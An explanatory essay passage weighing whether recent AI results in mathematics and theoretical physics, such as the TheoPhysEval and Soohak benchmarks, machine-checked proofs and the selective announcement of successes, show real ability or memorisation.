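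Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) did this by expanding every definition, and found that the statement does match. The audit also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. When the auditors deleted the word "closed", the proof failed, as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

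### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Famous results show what models can do at their best, while *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably they solve more ordinary research problems. Experts contributed 50 calculations from 11 areas of theoretical physics whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, were not public. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and a programming tool, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. If the 50 are a fair sample, its success rate on such problems is probably between 89% and almost 100%.

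Many of the problems are variations on published work. One is to calculate the Page time of a "black string", which is a kind of black hole. The Page time is a turning point in how information leaves it. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Knowing the published answer doesn't help to find the new one, and the researchers asked for numerical answers that would be very hard to guess.

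Chandra and colleagues do not rule out leaks, since some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems. But nearly all the problems would have had to leak to explain a score of 98%.

Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46 of the 50 right. Many of the problems need formulas from the literature, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of it. The models seem to have recalled the formulas but not the answers. The researchers call the problems "turn-the-crank" because known techniques extend a known result. The scores are therefore strong evidence against recall of stored answers but much weaker evidence against pattern matching based on a problem's structure.

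The problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and the researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Solving them takes broad knowledge, but many call for the same routine of finding a method, adapting it and calculating carefully. The 11 areas are therefore less independent than they appear.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared published and altered physics more directly. They gave five models 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that ask what follows if the theory's conditions change. The models scored between 49% and 68% on the published results and, without outside help, between 19% and 74% on the altered problems. The weakest model on the altered problems therefore scored at least 30 points higher on the published ones, as we would expect if it relied on recall. The strongest scored at least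 6 points lower on the published ones, so recall is a poor explanation for its success. However, the two sets may not be equally hard.

Models were much less reliable on new mathematics only months earlier. When *Soohak* appeared in May 2026, the best model averaged 30% on its 340 newly written research-level problems, and the best model with openly available weights averaged 14%. Another 99 questions were invalid as written, but strong models often tried to answer them anyway. Models made a similar mistake when they looked for tricks in riddles that had none.

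Tests like these are harder to build in subjects where experts can't put the answer in a form that a program can check. Chandra and colleagues had this difficulty even within physics, where they found many suitable problems in quantum field theory but few in some other areas. The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 are a close parallel outside mathematics and physics, but a program scores those too.

### New proofs from old techniques

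A sceptic can accept that the proofs are new and still say that they recombine known techniques. Claude's counterexample does this, since it modified a construction from a few weeks earlier. But most human proofs also recombine known techniques, and nobody concludes that the mathematicians memorised them.

Recombining known techniques also takes skill. Suppose a proof has ten steps and each uses one of 100 techniques. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. A model that finds the right one in days must be good at choosing what to try next. It may have learned this from patterns in other proofs. That would be pattern matching by structure, but pattern matching at this level is hard to distinguish from mathematical ability.

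Some combinations have surprised experts. A mathematician quoted by The Decoder (2026) said the proof about unit distances showed that number theory has more to offer such geometric questions than specialists had suspected. Other successes may be less remarkable than they look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so it can stay open even if it has an easy solution. This is plausible for some problems in a long catalogue, but it is a poor explanation for the invariant subspace problem, because specialists had worked on it for decades.

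### Successes chosen from many attempts

Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch result took, what it asked the model to do or how much people steered the model. OpenAI did release its prompt for another proof, in which it told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. In August, Anthropic (2026) published transcripts of its work on a result about Riemann's zeta function, which Claude reached only "after some encouraging prompts".

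This objection does not support the memorisation explanation, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written, however many problems a company tries. Selection does matter when estimating how often a model would solve a new problem of the same kind.

Erdős's problems give a rough idea of AI's success rate on open problems. About 380 of the roughly 1,000 problems had solutions by September 2025, and about 50 more were solved in early 2026. AI did not solve all 50, but even if it had, that would be about 8% of those still open. The success rate has probably risen since then. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems were solved between September and late November, but nobody has published the number of failures.

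The two kinds of evidence can give very different results at the same time. In May 2026, OpenAI's internal model solved a famous problem in geometry, while the best model on *Soohak* solved less than a third of a set of much less famous ones. The internal model may have been stronger, but it also needed to succeed only once. TheoPhysEval is better evidence of reliability because the researchers counted every problem, including the one GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

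People also contributed to some of the results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, while its system generated the mathematical arguments.

### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they see understanding as the real goal and solving problems as only a proxy for it, and they believe the race to solve famous problems harms mathematics. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) likewise describes the main purpose of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

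The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that a problem can be solved well before people understand the solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed it the next day. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein then drafted a 265-page guide to the proof, but that a central part of the guide's argument still depends on the code. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" about the solution, but noted that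 no human yet fully understands the proof.

Proving a hard theorem is good evidence of understanding in people, because hardly anyone can do it without understanding. A proof alone is weaker evidence that a model could explain which ideas matter or choose a good question to ask next, so those abilities need separate tests. But this doesn't make memorisation a better explanation for the proof.

### Fields where a program can check the answer

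Mathematics suits AI models unusually well because a program can check whether a proof is correct. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰), and a proof checker will find it. In a field without a checker, the same model would produce about five good answers among 5,000, and someone would have to work out which they were.

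The checker can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes targeted training easy. Such training could make a model very good at new proofs without improving it at law or medicine. The recent results cover optimisation, number theory, operator theory and the equations of fluid flow, but developers could train models for all of these in the same way. The results therefore support the argument from breadth less than the same number of successes would in fields that don't share a training method.

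Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks progress on tasks that can be checked automatically does not carry over to work that needs real-world experiments. The mathematical results can't show whether he is right, because a model that is good at proofs may or may not be good at designing experiments.

Chandra and colleagues point out that in physics research, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has proposed a theory and chosen a question to ask about it. When they wrote in October 2026, AI agents working alone had solved major open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite near-perfect scores on such calculations.
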